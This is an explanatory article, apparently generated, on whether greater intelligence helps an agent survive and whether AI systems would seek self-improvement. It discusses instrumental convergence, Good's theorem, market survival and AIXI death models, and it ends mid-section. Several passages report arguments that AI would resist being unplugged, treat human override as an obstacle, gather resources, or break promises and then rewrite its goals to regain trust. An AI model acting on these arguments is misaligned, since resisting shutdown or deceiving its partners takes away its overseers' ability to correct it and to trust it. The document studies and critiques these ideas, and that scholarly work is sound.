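# Does greater intelligence make an agent more likely to survive, and would AI systems therefore seek it?

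## The claim, its terms and the argument built on it

Researchers in evolutionary biology, decision theory and artificial intelligence (AI) study whether greater intelligence makes an agent more likely to survive. The question arises for biologists when they ask why high intelligence is so rare among living things. It arises for AI researchers in an argument about what very capable systems would do, which starts from the premise that an agent becomes safer and more successful as it gets smarter. If that is true, a capable AI system would have a reason to make itself smarter for almost any task its designers gave it, and its efforts to do so would affect the people and the natural environment around it.

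The computer scientist Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), claiming that even a chess-playing robot would try to improve itself, collect resources and stop people from unplugging it unless it was designed very carefully. Many later writers use two general theses from the philosopher Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes how the subject remained a thought experiment for years. Laboratories turned to controlled experiments after language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply) gained access to files, programming tools and email.

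The premise about intelligence had already come up in a dispute about life on other planets. In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*, Mayr and Sagan (1996) disagreed over how often evolution would produce creatures able to build radio telescopes. Sagan, an astronomer, saw a trend towards intelligence in the fossil record and held that, all else being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid". Mayr, an evolutionary biologist, replied that life on Earth refutes this principle, because bacteria, fungi and plants should have evolved intelligence if it were better, and they never did. The disagreement is partly verbal, because Sagan's proviso excludes the drawbacks of intelligence and Mayr's count of lineages includes them.

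### Agents, intelligence and goals

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions based on what it perceives and what it aims at. A dog that sits because sitting has earned it treats is an agent, and so is a chess program. A language model on its own is a doubtful case, but it can be part of a larger system that fits the definition. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) describes systems in which a person supplies an objective, the model draws up a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and updates it as results come in.

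*Intelligence* is the ability to reach one's goals across many different environments. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) arrived at nearly the same wording in *Universal Intelligence* after comparing definitions that psychologists had proposed. They point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. Kasparov is more intelligent in this sense, even if Deep Blue beats him at ordinary chess. Brain size and test scores are only proxies for this ability.

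This definition does not include survival, though some others do. The psychologist Anne Anastasi, whom Legg and Hutter quote, described intelligence as the combination of abilities that people need to survive and advance within a particular culture. Defining intelligence that way makes it true by definition that intelligence helps survival, which leaves nothing to investigate. But if survival or number of offspring were itself the measure of success, Legg and Hutter remark, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

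A *final goal* is something an agent values for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues only because it helps with a further goal. Bostrom imagines an AI whose one final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. A working camera would be an instrumental goal for that system. *Self-preservation*, meaning behaviour that favours an agent's own continued operation, might be another, because the system can't count once it stops running. The term doesn't imply feelings or consciousness, since this reason applies without them.

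The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If it is true, the sand-counter could be far more intelligent than any human and still count sand. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and that skill can serve any end. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish a strong reading of the thesis from a weak one. The strong reading is that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, while the weak reading is that for almost any pairing there is at least one environment that allows it.

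*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that a few instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, serve almost any final goal. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a random stranger. We don't know what the stranger cares about most, but we can reasonably guess that they value health and wealth, because these help with nearly every aim. If orthogonality holds, an observer can learn almost nothing about an agent's final goals from how intelligent it is, but if convergence holds, the observer can still predict some of what the agent will do.

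### What it is that survives

*Survival* is an agent's continued existence, which can mean that the individual continues, that its lineage or copies do, or that its goals do. People seldom notice these differences in humans and animals, but in software it is easy to make one of the three continue without the others.

Suppose a program whose final goal is to make paperclips runs on one computer. Its operator copies it to a second computer and wipes the first. If the individual is the program running on that first machine, it has ended, but its lineage and goal continue. The operator then rewrites the copy to make thumbtacks instead, so the lineage continues without the goal. Later, another firm with no access to the code builds its own paperclip-maker. An agent is again pursuing the original goal, but it isn't descended from the original program.

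Bostrom argues that preserving its goals may matter more to a software agent than its own survival. An agent that can switch bodies or copy itself exactly need not care much about any one physical copy. But it has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because a future version with different goals would no longer work towards the present ones. An unintended change of this kind is called *goal drift*, and self-improvement could cause it. On Bostrom's account, humans seem different because survival is usually one of their final goals.

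Lineages also survive or die out without anyone aiming at it. Bacteria have lasted for billions of years without planning to. *Selection* is any process in which some agents persist or multiply and others disappear, whatever the agents want. Intelligence can therefore help a lineage survive without helping the individuals in it, or help a goal survive without helping the program that first had it.

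### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that intelligence helps an agent survive comes in a weak, an average and a universal version.

The weak version of the claim is that some intelligence helps some agents survive. A delivery robot that can recognise a staircase will probably outlast one that cannot. The average version is that more intelligence helps on average in familiar environments, meaning those similar to where the agent acquired its skills. On the streets where the robots trained, the better planners last longer as a group, though a lorry may still hit the best one. The universal version is that every increase in intelligence helps in every environment, so no robot would ever have lasted longer with slightly poorer judgement. Only the universal version makes intelligence *reliable* in the strict sense, but a single counterexample would refute it without refuting the other two.

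The formal measure that Legg and Hutter propose is an average in this sense, although it runs over far more than familiar environments. They represent an agent as a rule π, which picks the next action in view of everything that has happened so far, and an environment as a rule μ, which sends back observations and rewards. Reward stands for progress towards the goal. The intelligence of the agent is then

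$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here V is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment whose rules a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

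The measure is a sum across environments, so an agent can score higher overall than a rival and still do worse in one environment. Deep Blue, for example, would have a very low total despite doing extremely well at chess. Because the measure adds up reward, a high score goes with a long life only where staying alive brings reward or is needed to collect it.

Legg and Hutter also describe a game in which the intelligent answer is fatal. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks for a yes or a no. The player receives the note for saying yes and loses it for saying no. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player has learned to say yes, but does not know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in round thirteen. Someone not intelligent enough to have spotted the pattern may say no and live. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the intelligent answer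 given what the player knows, because they take intelligence to consist in choosing what one should expect to work. The average version of the claim allows for exceptions like this, but the universal version has to hold in this game and in any other that someone might devise.

### The argument in steps

*Self-improvement* means that an agent raises its own intelligence, either by changing itself or by building a more capable successor. The argument has four premises and two conclusions.

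- P1: Greater intelligence raises an agent's chances of surviving and of reaching its goals.
- P2: Survival and ability serve almost any goal.
- P3: A capable agent will see this, and it can raise its intelligence at an acceptable price.
- C1: So a capable agent will seek self-improvement.
- P4: Self-improvement needs energy, materials and freedom from interference.
- C2: So a capable agent will affect people and the natural environment.

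P1 combines a claim about goals with a claim about survival, and the two need different support. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) states the first, that the more intelligent an agent is, the more control it will have over whatever in its environment bears on its goals. That is nearly true by the definition of intelligence, but the claim about survival is not, since a bomb-disposal robot may do its job best by rolling onto the bomb. P1 also doesn't specify how strong the claim is, and the conclusions depend on this. On the average version, C1 covers only what capable agents will tend to do in conditions they know.

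P2 applies instrumental convergence to survival and ability. For survival, Tarsney repeats the stock illustration that a dead agent cannot fetch the coffee. For ability, Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip-making AI, at first less intelligent than a human, which works out that it could eventually make more paperclips if it were smarter. It therefore seeks intelligence only as a means of making paperclips. Tarsney lists cognitive self-enhancement among the proposed convergent goals, along with resources, information and keeping one's options open, and suggests that many if not all of them are forms of power.

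The argument needs P3 to get from P2 to C1. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) distinguishes two claims in Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence. The first is that certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Many later definitions keep only the first claim, as P2 does. But agents don't always pursue what would be useful to them. Money serves most people's goals, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they were sure of getting away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law.

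The parallel argument about switching an AI system off has the same gap. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out that argument in three steps: self-preservation would help agents with a wide range of goals, so those agents are likely to pursue it, so they are likely to avoid shutdown. Thorstad argues that the move from the first step to the second needs an assumption about everything else the agent values and how much it values each thing. In P3, the words "at an acceptable price" stand in for that assumption. The "price" includes time, effort and computing power, the risk of goal drift, and any loss to the agent's other goals. P3 also requires the agent to notice the opportunity, which Bostrom thinks more intelligent agents are more likely to do.

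P4 concerns what an agent needs in order to improve itself. An agent that wants to think faster or remember more needs machines and power. It also needs people not to interfere, since anyone who can switch it off, rewrite it or overrule it can end the improvement. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal. C2 might be true even if C1 were false. Omohundro counts space, time, free energy and matter as directly useful for almost all goals, so an agent with no interest in self-improvement could still compete with people for them.

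The verb in C2 is deliberately neutral, because an agent can affect its surroundings by helping, harming or using up what others need. Everitt and colleagues expect that when two agents of very different intelligence have conflicting goals in a shared environment, the more intelligent one will typically succeed. That prediction depends on a conflict, which is not part of C2. C2 is also much weaker than the claim that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which Thorstad treats as a separate thesis that needs its own argument.

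Another argument reaches C1 without P2 by holding that an agent may seek intelligence for its own sake, as a final goal. This view is associated with the philosopher Nick Land. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* reaches a related conclusion, arguing that selection systematically favours goals that involve intelligence among agents that persist, improve themselves and compete.

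## When better information and reasoning help an agent, and when they do not

P1 is the premise that greater intelligence raises an agent's chances of surviving and of reaching its goals. Its best theoretical support is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good proved that an agent acting alone never lowers its expected utility by gathering free information before it decides. *Utility* is a number that measures how well an outcome serves the agent's goals. *Expected utility* is the average utility of all possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is.

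Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Good was replying to the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer imagined someone thinking of betting on a racehorse. This person could estimate the horse's chance of winning from the single fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from everything they know about the race. Each estimate may be correct relative to the evidence behind it, so Ayer asked why anyone should prefer the one that uses more evidence. Good answered that acting on more evidence gives better results on average. The mathematician Frank Ramsey had proved much the same thing in a note that went unread in Cambridge until 1986, and the logician Janina Hosiasson published a forerunner of the result in 1931.

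### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent must choose one of several acts, numbered *j*, without knowing which of several hypotheses H<sub>i</sub> is true. Let u<sub>ij</sub> be the utility of act *j* if H<sub>i</sub> is true. An agent that chooses at once will take the act with the highest expected utility, which is worth

$$\max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

Now suppose the agent can first make a free observation with possible results E<sub>k</sub>. After each result it will revise its probabilities and take whichever act then looks best. It doesn't yet know which result it will get, so it averages over them:

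$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j \sum_i P(H_i \mid E_k)\,u_{ij}$$

To compare the two, let f(j,k) be the part of act *j*'s expected utility that comes from the cases in which the result is E<sub>k</sub>. The theorem then comes down to one inequality:

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\geq\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

On the left, the agent picks the best act for each result, while on the right it has to use one act for all of them. The informed agent could still use the same act every time, so it can't expect to do worse. The two sides are equal when one act is best whatever the result, because the observation then doesn't affect the choice.

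Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to tax policy. A government that wants the highest total after-tax income can impose one tax system on the whole United States or give each state the system that works best there. The second policy produces at least as much after-tax income, because every state does at least as well under it.

The proof depends on several assumptions. "Free" means that the observation takes no money or time and that the agent gives up no other opportunities to make it. Making the observation must not affect anything that determines how well the acts turn out. The agent must also revise its probabilities correctly, choose the act with the highest expected utility, and know in advance that it will do both.

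Even then, the theorem is about expected results, so a racing tip can mislead a bettor who was right to listen to it. The expectation also depends on the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Hosiasson's 1931 paper contains two arguments that show the difference this makes. In one, the bettor's probabilities match how often the events happen, and more evidence increases what the bettor actually wins over many bets. The other makes no such strong assumption and shows only that more evidence increases what the bettor expects to win.

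### An example with a mushroom

An agent finds a mushroom with a 0.1 probability of being deadly. Eating it is worth +1 if it is safe and −20 if it is deadly, and leaving it is worth 0. The expected utility of eating is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so the agent leaves the mushroom alone.

Then the agent gets a free test that passes every safe mushroom and one in five poisonous mushrooms. The probability that the mushroom is safe and passes is 0.9, and the probability that it is poisonous and passes is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If the agent eats whatever passes, its expected utility is 0.9 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.5. The test raises the agent's expected utility from 0 to 0.5, as Good's theorem allows, and also raises its risk of death from 0 to 2%.

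The agent has made no mistake here. It wants to eat as well as to live, and the test made eating worth the risk. What the same test does to an agent's chance of survival depends on how much the agent has to lose:

| Utility of eating a poisonous mushroom | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | Eats; 10% risk of death | Eats what passes; 2% risk |
| −20 | Abstains; no risk | Eats what passes; 2% risk |
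| −50 | Abstains; no risk | Abstains; no risk |

Expected utility does not fall in any row, but the risk of death falls in one, rises in another and stays the same in the third. Better reasoning helps an agent achieve its goals, and it helps the agent survive only as far as those goals require survival. If survival is the agent's only goal, its expected utility is its probability of surviving, and by the agent's own estimate, free information can never lower that probability.

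The effect on survival can also change direction as information improves. Suppose the agent whose loss is 20 gets a second test, independent of the first and equally accurate. Only 0.4% of all mushrooms are poisonous and pass both tests, so the agent's risk drops from 2% to 0.4% and its expected utility rises to 0.82. A perfect test would return the risk to zero, where it was when the agent had no test and ate no mushrooms. This agent is therefore in more danger with moderately good information than with none or with perfect information, because it eats the mushrooms that pass and some of them are poisonous.

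### Copying a simpler agent

Good's theorem is about information, while intelligence also includes the ability to reason and plan. Good's agent already reasons perfectly, so the theorem can't show what an agent would gain from reasoning better. A related argument covers better reasoning. If a smarter agent can do everything a simpler one can, its best option is at least as good as the simpler agent's, because it can always copy the simpler agent's behaviour.

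This argument has the same limitation for survival. The agent with the mushroom test could copy an agent without one by ignoring the result and going hungry. That would eliminate its risk of death but lower its expected utility by half a unit, so the agent has no reason to do it. Likewise, a clever player in Legg and Hutter's game with the fatal thirteenth round could copy someone who had missed the pattern, but would have no reason to.

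The copying argument also assumes that the extra ability requires no extra resources, that the smarter agent can tell when copying would be better, and that everyone else treats it as they would the simpler agent. The rest of this section describes what happens when these assumptions or Good's fail.

### When information has a price or misleads

An agent should run a test only if it expects to gain more from the test than it loses by running it. The first mushroom test is worth 0.5, the second adds 0.32, and a third of the same kind would add only 0.064. If the agent loses 0.1 by running each test, it does best to stop after two and accept the remaining 0.4% risk, because a third would make it slightly safer but worse off overall.

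Thinking takes time. A climber who hears rocks falling may have two seconds to move. If calculating exactly where the rocks will land takes five, the climber may be safer following a rough rule such as "get under the overhang". A more intelligent climber might know when to use the rough rule, but deciding how long to think also takes time. Thinking also uses energy, and a lot of it in animals with big brains. Gathering information can be dangerous too, as when an agent learns which mushrooms are poisonous by eating them.

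Ahmed and Salow give an example in which looking at a clock makes someone worse off, even though the look is free and does no other harm. The clock has no markings and one hand, which points in one of 60 directions. An onlooker can judge the direction only to within one step, so if the hand is at 53, a glance shows only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three positions are even, so the onlooker thinks the position is probably even, although it is odd. Whenever the hand is at an even position, the onlooker thinks it is probably odd.

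Now suppose the onlooker can pay 60 cents for a bet on "odd" or on "even" that returns a dollar if it wins. Before looking, the onlooker gives each bet a 50% chance of winning, so buys neither. After looking, the onlooker gives one of them a 67% chance, so buys it and loses 60 cents every time.

The trick works only if people can receive evidence without knowing exactly what evidence they have received. Someone who knew that the glance had narrowed the position down to 52, 53 and 54 could work out that the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow admit that philosophers disagree about whether evidence can be like this. They also consider the objection that a glance would make the middle position seem much more likely than its neighbours, which would lead the onlooker to the winning bet. The example shows that Good's theorem needs an assumption about perception that isn't obviously true. But the example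 itself depends on disputed assumptions, and it gives less reason to doubt P1 than the cases involving other agents do.

### When others react to what an agent knows

Good's theorem assumes that gathering information doesn't change how well the available acts turn out. This assumption can easily fail when someone is watching the agent or has predicted whether it will look. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a choice between a black box and a white box, in which the chooser can first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected the chooser to look, and $2 in the white box if she didn't. The other box is empty. The chooser thinks each prediction equally likely.

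Someone who doesn't look will take the white box and can expect an average of $1. Someone who does look will conclude that the predictor probably foresaw it, and will take the black box. Judged before looking, that plan is worth only 50 cents, because looking now can't change what is already in the boxes. The weather has nothing to do with the money, but finding out about it still costs the chooser 50 cents on average. (This calculation uses *causal decision theory*, which counts only what an act would bring about and ignores what it would merely indicate.)

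Ordinary strategic situations can produce the same effect without a predictor. Liu's *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* describes a two-player game in which one player gets 2 if uninformed, 1 if informed and the other player knows it, and 3 if informed in secret. A business example with suitable payoffs gives the same three results.

An investor decides whether to put money into a joint venture. The partner can cooperate or try one of two schemes for taking the profits. Only one scheme works, and each is equally likely to be that one. If the investor invests, cooperation gives each of them 2. The working scheme gives the partner 3, the failing scheme gives the partner 0, and the investor gets nothing either way. If the investor stays out, the investor keeps 1, and the partner runs a venture a third of the size, so each of the partner's payoffs falls to a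 third.

| What the partner knows | Investor's choice | Partner's choice | Investor gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about which scheme works | Invests | Cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| Which scheme works, and the investor is aware of this | Stays out | Uses the working scheme | 1 | 1 |
| Which scheme works, and the investor doesn't suspect it | Invests | Uses the working scheme | 0 | 3 |

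A partner who doesn't know which scheme works would average 1.5 by guessing, which is less than the 2 from cooperating, so the investor can expect cooperation and invests. A partner who knows which scheme works can get 3 by cheating, so an investor who is aware that the partner knows stays out. The information cuts the partner's payoff from 2 to 1, even though it is true, free and useful. This refutes the universal version of P1, that every increase in intelligence helps in every environment, provided that intelligence includes the ability to find things out.

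A clever partner would see the problem and choose to stay ignorant, and so would Liu's player, who prefers the game without the information. In that respect intelligence still helps. But the investor has to believe that the partner hasn't looked. If the partner could look secretly and lose nothing by it, the investor would expect this, because a trusted partner gains by looking. The investor would then stay out even if the partner never looked. An agent can therefore be worse off because it is able to find something out, and it is hard to avoid this harm by choosing not to look.

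More information can also directly reduce an agent's chance of survival. A hostage who has seen the kidnapper's face is in more danger than one who wore a blindfold, if the kidnapper knows who saw it. In his work on bargaining, the economist Thomas Schelling made the broader point that ignorance can be an advantage, because a threat has no effect on someone who can't receive it.

Public information can even hurt everyone, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971. Suppose a flood will destroy the harvest of one of two farmers, and neither knows whose. Both would agree to share the surviving harvest. But if a perfect forecast arrives before they sign, the lucky farmer will refuse, and neither will have had any insurance. Before the forecast, both therefore had reason to want it delayed until they had signed.

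Secrecy restores the value of information in the investor's game, but Liu shows that it doesn't always. Some agents can't assign an event a single probability, only a range. Learning a fact can widen that range, which decision theorists call *dilation*. An agent that chooses by the worst case in the range may then prefer less information, even when nobody else would know that it had more.

### When others treat a rational agent worse

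Miller and colleagues hold that a rational agent does better than an irrational one in almost any situation, but they allow two exceptions. Others may treat the agent worse because they know it is rational, or the agent's final goal may partly be to be irrational.

They illustrate the first exception with an AI that wants a woman called Alice to do it a favour. Suppose the AI would gain 3 from the favour and Alice would lose 1 by doing it, so the AI promises her a reward that would leave it 1 worse off and her 2 better off. Both would gain from the deal. But once Alice has done the favour, a purely self-interested AI has no reason to give her the reward. Alice can see this, so she refuses and the AI gets nothing. A simpler machine that always kept its promises would have gained 2. Threats can fail in the same way, because once the target has ignored a threat, carrying it out usually leaves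 the agent worse off.

The copying argument fails here. A clever agent can copy the honest machine's actions by paying what it promised, but this helps only if Alice believes beforehand that it will pay. A reputation for honesty can solve the problem when agents deal with each other repeatedly. Miller and colleagues argue that reputation works less well for an AI that can rewrite its own goals. Such an AI could break a promise and then change itself to regain trust, so it has less to lose by cheating, and others have less reason to rely on its record.

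They suggest that the AI might instead visibly change its goals so that it really values keeping its word. That could help it survive, but it would have to give up part of its original goals.

Miller and colleagues note that an AI far more powerful than everyone else wouldn't need to worry about how others treated it. Being penalized for known intelligence is therefore most serious for an agent that still depends on others, such as people who can switch it off.

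### Do markets reward the best predictors?

In economics, the *market selection hypothesis* is the idea that traders who predict well take money from those who predict badly, until only accurate traders are left. Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, trace it to Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman. If it is true, it supports P1 in a way that Good's theorem can't, because it connects good judgement with survival under competition. Survival here means staying in the market with a share of wealth that doesn't shrink to nothing, so a trader who fails to survive in this sense may still be alive.

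Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, tested the hypothesis in a mathematical model. Their main finding is that in *complete* markets, where traders can bet on every possible event, survival depends on both how accurate a trader's beliefs are and how patient the trader is. The *discount factor* β, a number between 0 and 1, measures patience. A trader with a factor of 0.95 values consumption in the next period 95% as much as the same consumption now. More patient traders save more.

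In the simple case where the same probabilities apply in every period, each trader has a *survival index*, which Blume and Easley define in *The Market Organism* (2006):

$$s_i = \log \beta_i - \sum_s \rho_s \log \frac{\rho_s}{\rho^i_s}$$

Here ρ<sub>s</sub> is the true probability of event *s*, and ρ<sup>i</sup><sub>s</sub> is the probability that trader *i* assigns to it. The sum is the *relative entropy* of the truth with respect to the trader's beliefs. It is zero when the beliefs are exactly right and grows as they get worse. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes.

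Suppose the traders bet on a fair coin. Trader A has a discount factor of 0.95 and correctly believes that the probability of heads is 0.5. Trader B has a discount factor of 0.98 and wrongly believes that the probability is 0.6.

- A's index is log 0.95 − 0 ≈ −0.051.
- B's index is log 0.98 − [0.5 log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.4)] ≈ −0.020 − 0.020 ≈ −0.041.

B has the higher index, so the less accurate trader outlasts the more accurate one. In a simple version of the model, A spends 5% of its wealth each period and B spends 2%. Each invests the rest, dividing it between heads and tails according to its beliefs. Heads multiplies A's wealth relative to B's by (0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.98 × 0.6), or about 0.81. Tails multiplies it by (0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.98 × 0.4), or about 1.21. One head and one tail leave A about 2% poorer relative to B, so A's relative wealth halves roughly every 65 periods. B eventually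 owns nearly everything, so market prices end up reflecting its mistaken belief.

If both traders had a discount factor of 0.95, B's index would be about −0.072 and A would drive B out. B needs a factor above roughly 0.97 to make up for its mistake. So accuracy helps a trader survive when everything else is equal. In the original example, though, A vanishes because it prefers to spend its money sooner, and it has no reason to regret that. As with the mushroom, good judgement helps an agent get what it wants, which may not be to last as long as possible.

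Blume and Easley also studied traders who learn from experience. If these traders all consider the truth possible, they all find it eventually, but those who consider fewer possibilities find it faster and so do better in the market. This is a problem for P1 if intelligence means succeeding across many environments, because an agent prepared for many environments can lose to a specialist that happens to be in the right one.

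Attitudes to risk also matter in some models. Suppose two gamblers both know that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and can bet on it at even odds. One wants the highest average winnings, so stakes everything on each toss. After ten tosses, this gambler has about six times the starting money on average, but a 99.4% chance of being bankrupt. The other stakes a fifth of the money each time and never goes bankrupt. Both have the same information and reason correctly, so the difference in their risk of bankruptcy comes from their different goals.

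A 1992 model by Blume and Easley gave a similar result for traders who all save at the same rate. Coury and Sciubba describe how traders with correct beliefs can vanish in that model if they have the wrong attitude to risk, while traders with mistaken beliefs can survive if their mistakes happen to produce better investments. They conclude that "expected utility maximisation and survival are distinct objectives". Risk attitudes do not affect survival in the 2006 model, partly because its traders choose how much to save and none would accept a real chance of having nothing.

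Copying others doesn't reliably save a trader from ruin either. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, analysed a trader who always adopts the beliefs of whoever has done best so far. If two other traders are equally inaccurate and keep overtaking each other, the copier switches a little late each time, because it can't recognise a new leader until that leader has pulled ahead. The losses from these delays add up until the copier is ruined, even if trading is free. Comparing traders two at a time, as Blume and Easley's 2006 analysis does, would wrongly suggest that the copier comes to dominate the market. The copying argument works only for an agent that can tell in advance which model to follow.

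The hypothesis fails more seriously in *incomplete* markets, where traders can't bet on every event. An accurate trader can profit from someone else's mistake only if there is a way to bet against it. Suppose traders can bet on whether it will be sunny, but not on whether a day without sun will bring rain or snow. If rain and snow affect their incomes in the same way, two traders who disagree only about rain and snow will make the same trades, and neither will gain on the other, however wrong one is. Blume and Easley also give an example in which an overly optimistic trader comes to dominate the market by saving too much.

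Coury and Sciubba go further and show that a trader can survive in such a market despite being less patient and less accurate than a rival with correct beliefs. The trader's mistaken beliefs affect market prices, so if the trader learned the truth, prices would change and the trader might no longer survive.

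## Ideal learning agents and the risk of their own destruction

Good's theorem covers observations that don't themselves leave the agent worse off. But an agent in an unfamiliar world often has to try an action to learn its effects, and some actions would destroy the agent. Researchers have studied this problem with mathematical models of ideal learners, which have unlimited computing power, so slow thinking can't be the reason when one of them dies.

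### AIXI

The best-known ideal learner is AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000. It acts in rounds. In each round it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explains how it chooses:

1. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and rewards, and discards those that don't fit what has happened so far.
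2. It weights the remaining programs by simplicity, halving the weight for every extra bit of length.
3. For every plan it could follow, it works out the future reward under each program and averages the results using the weights.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, sees what happens and starts again.

Suppose only two programs fit the past, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Under the shorter program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. Under the longer one, the left button gives nothing and the right gives 3. Pressing left has an expected reward of 0.8 and pressing right 0.6, so AIXI presses left if this is its last round. With more rounds to come, it would also consider what it could learn from each press.

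Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence uses the same weights, so AIXI has the highest possible score. But *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that AIXI doesn't earn the most reward in every environment.

No computer can run AIXI, because no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever produce its next output. A computer could at best produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's choice, with no way to tell when it has settled. Programmers have built rough approximations, which learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given the rules.

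### How the model represents death

Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing output, and AIXI has no way to identify and remove them all. Its probabilities for the next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, meaning that the individual agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. If AIXI expects a red light with probability 0.7 and a green light with probability 0.25, and no other observation is possible, the missing 0.05 is its estimated chance of death.

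Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises reward treats this kind of death exactly like a state in which it receives a reward of 0 forever. The value is 0, without anyone having to choose it, because rewards the agent never receives add nothing to its total.

An agent that knows its environment perfectly will therefore never take an action that means certain death if rewards are never negative and it has some way to earn more than zero. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action as soon as one is available.

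For example, suppose a robot can either work or switch itself off for good. It weights the first round's reward by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on, so the weights add up to 1. Each round of work gives a reward of 0.4. Working forever is worth 0.4 and switching off is worth 0, so the robot works. Now its designer subtracts 1 from every reward. Working forever is worth −0.6, but switching off is still worth 0, so the robot switches itself off at once. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices because it lowers the value of every option equally, but here it doesn't lower the value of switching off.

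The same change can make an agent reckless when death is possible but not certain. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment with a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky action that gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of killing the agent before it receives the reward. The first row below shows this example. Both rewards are 0.75 lower in the second row and 3 lower in the third.

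| Safe reward | Risky reward | Value of always playing safe | Value of always taking the risk | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | Safe |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.42 | Risky |
| −2 | −1 | −2 | −0.33 | Risky |

In the second row the agent takes the risk even though both rewards are positive, because staying alive is now worth less to it.

These cases are also counterexamples to the survival half of P1 in its universal version. When all rewards are negative, an agent intelligent enough to find the off switch shuts itself down, while a less intelligent one that never finds it keeps running. The more intelligent agent still does better by its own goals, so the half of P1 about goals is unaffected.

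Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use the effect as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself further. They admit that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

The results depend on reading the missing probability as death, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for that reading. A program that stops making predictions may just be a poor predictor. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, and having the agent assume the worst rewards that the environment could still give it. In their example the lowest possible reward is 1, so the agent would expect at least 1 per round even after its predictions ran out. The risky action would then be worth 4/3, and the agent would prefer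 it. Adding a constant to every reward, or subtracting one, would no longer change any choice, because the worst case would shift by the same amount. So the agent's apparent interest in survival comes partly from how the modeller interprets the missing probability.

### Survival as misleading evidence

AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to estimate its risk of death. Martin and colleagues prove that this estimate, on the path AIXI actually follows, tends to zero however great the real risk is.

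In a simplified case, an agent thinks its daily work is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10% risk of death each day. The work is in fact dangerous. If the agent is still alive after 20 days, it thinks there is only an 11% chance that the work is dangerous, because it would probably have died by then if it were. It now puts its risk of dying the next day at about 1%. If it survives 50 days, it puts that risk at about 0.05%, although the actual risk is still 10%.

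The agent has reasoned correctly, since surviving is evidence of safety. But the evidence that would correct its estimate is its own death, and it can't learn from that. Of a thousand agents in this position, about 120 would survive the first 20 days, and all of them would be too confident. Greater intelligence wouldn't help them, because they already draw the right conclusion from what they have seen.

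Under the theorem, AIXI loses its caution only about dangers that it has faced and survived. If it believes that stepping off a cliff is fatal, it will stay on the path. Walking there safely gives it no information about the cliff, so it can go on believing that the drop is deadly.

### Why a thorough explorer does not last

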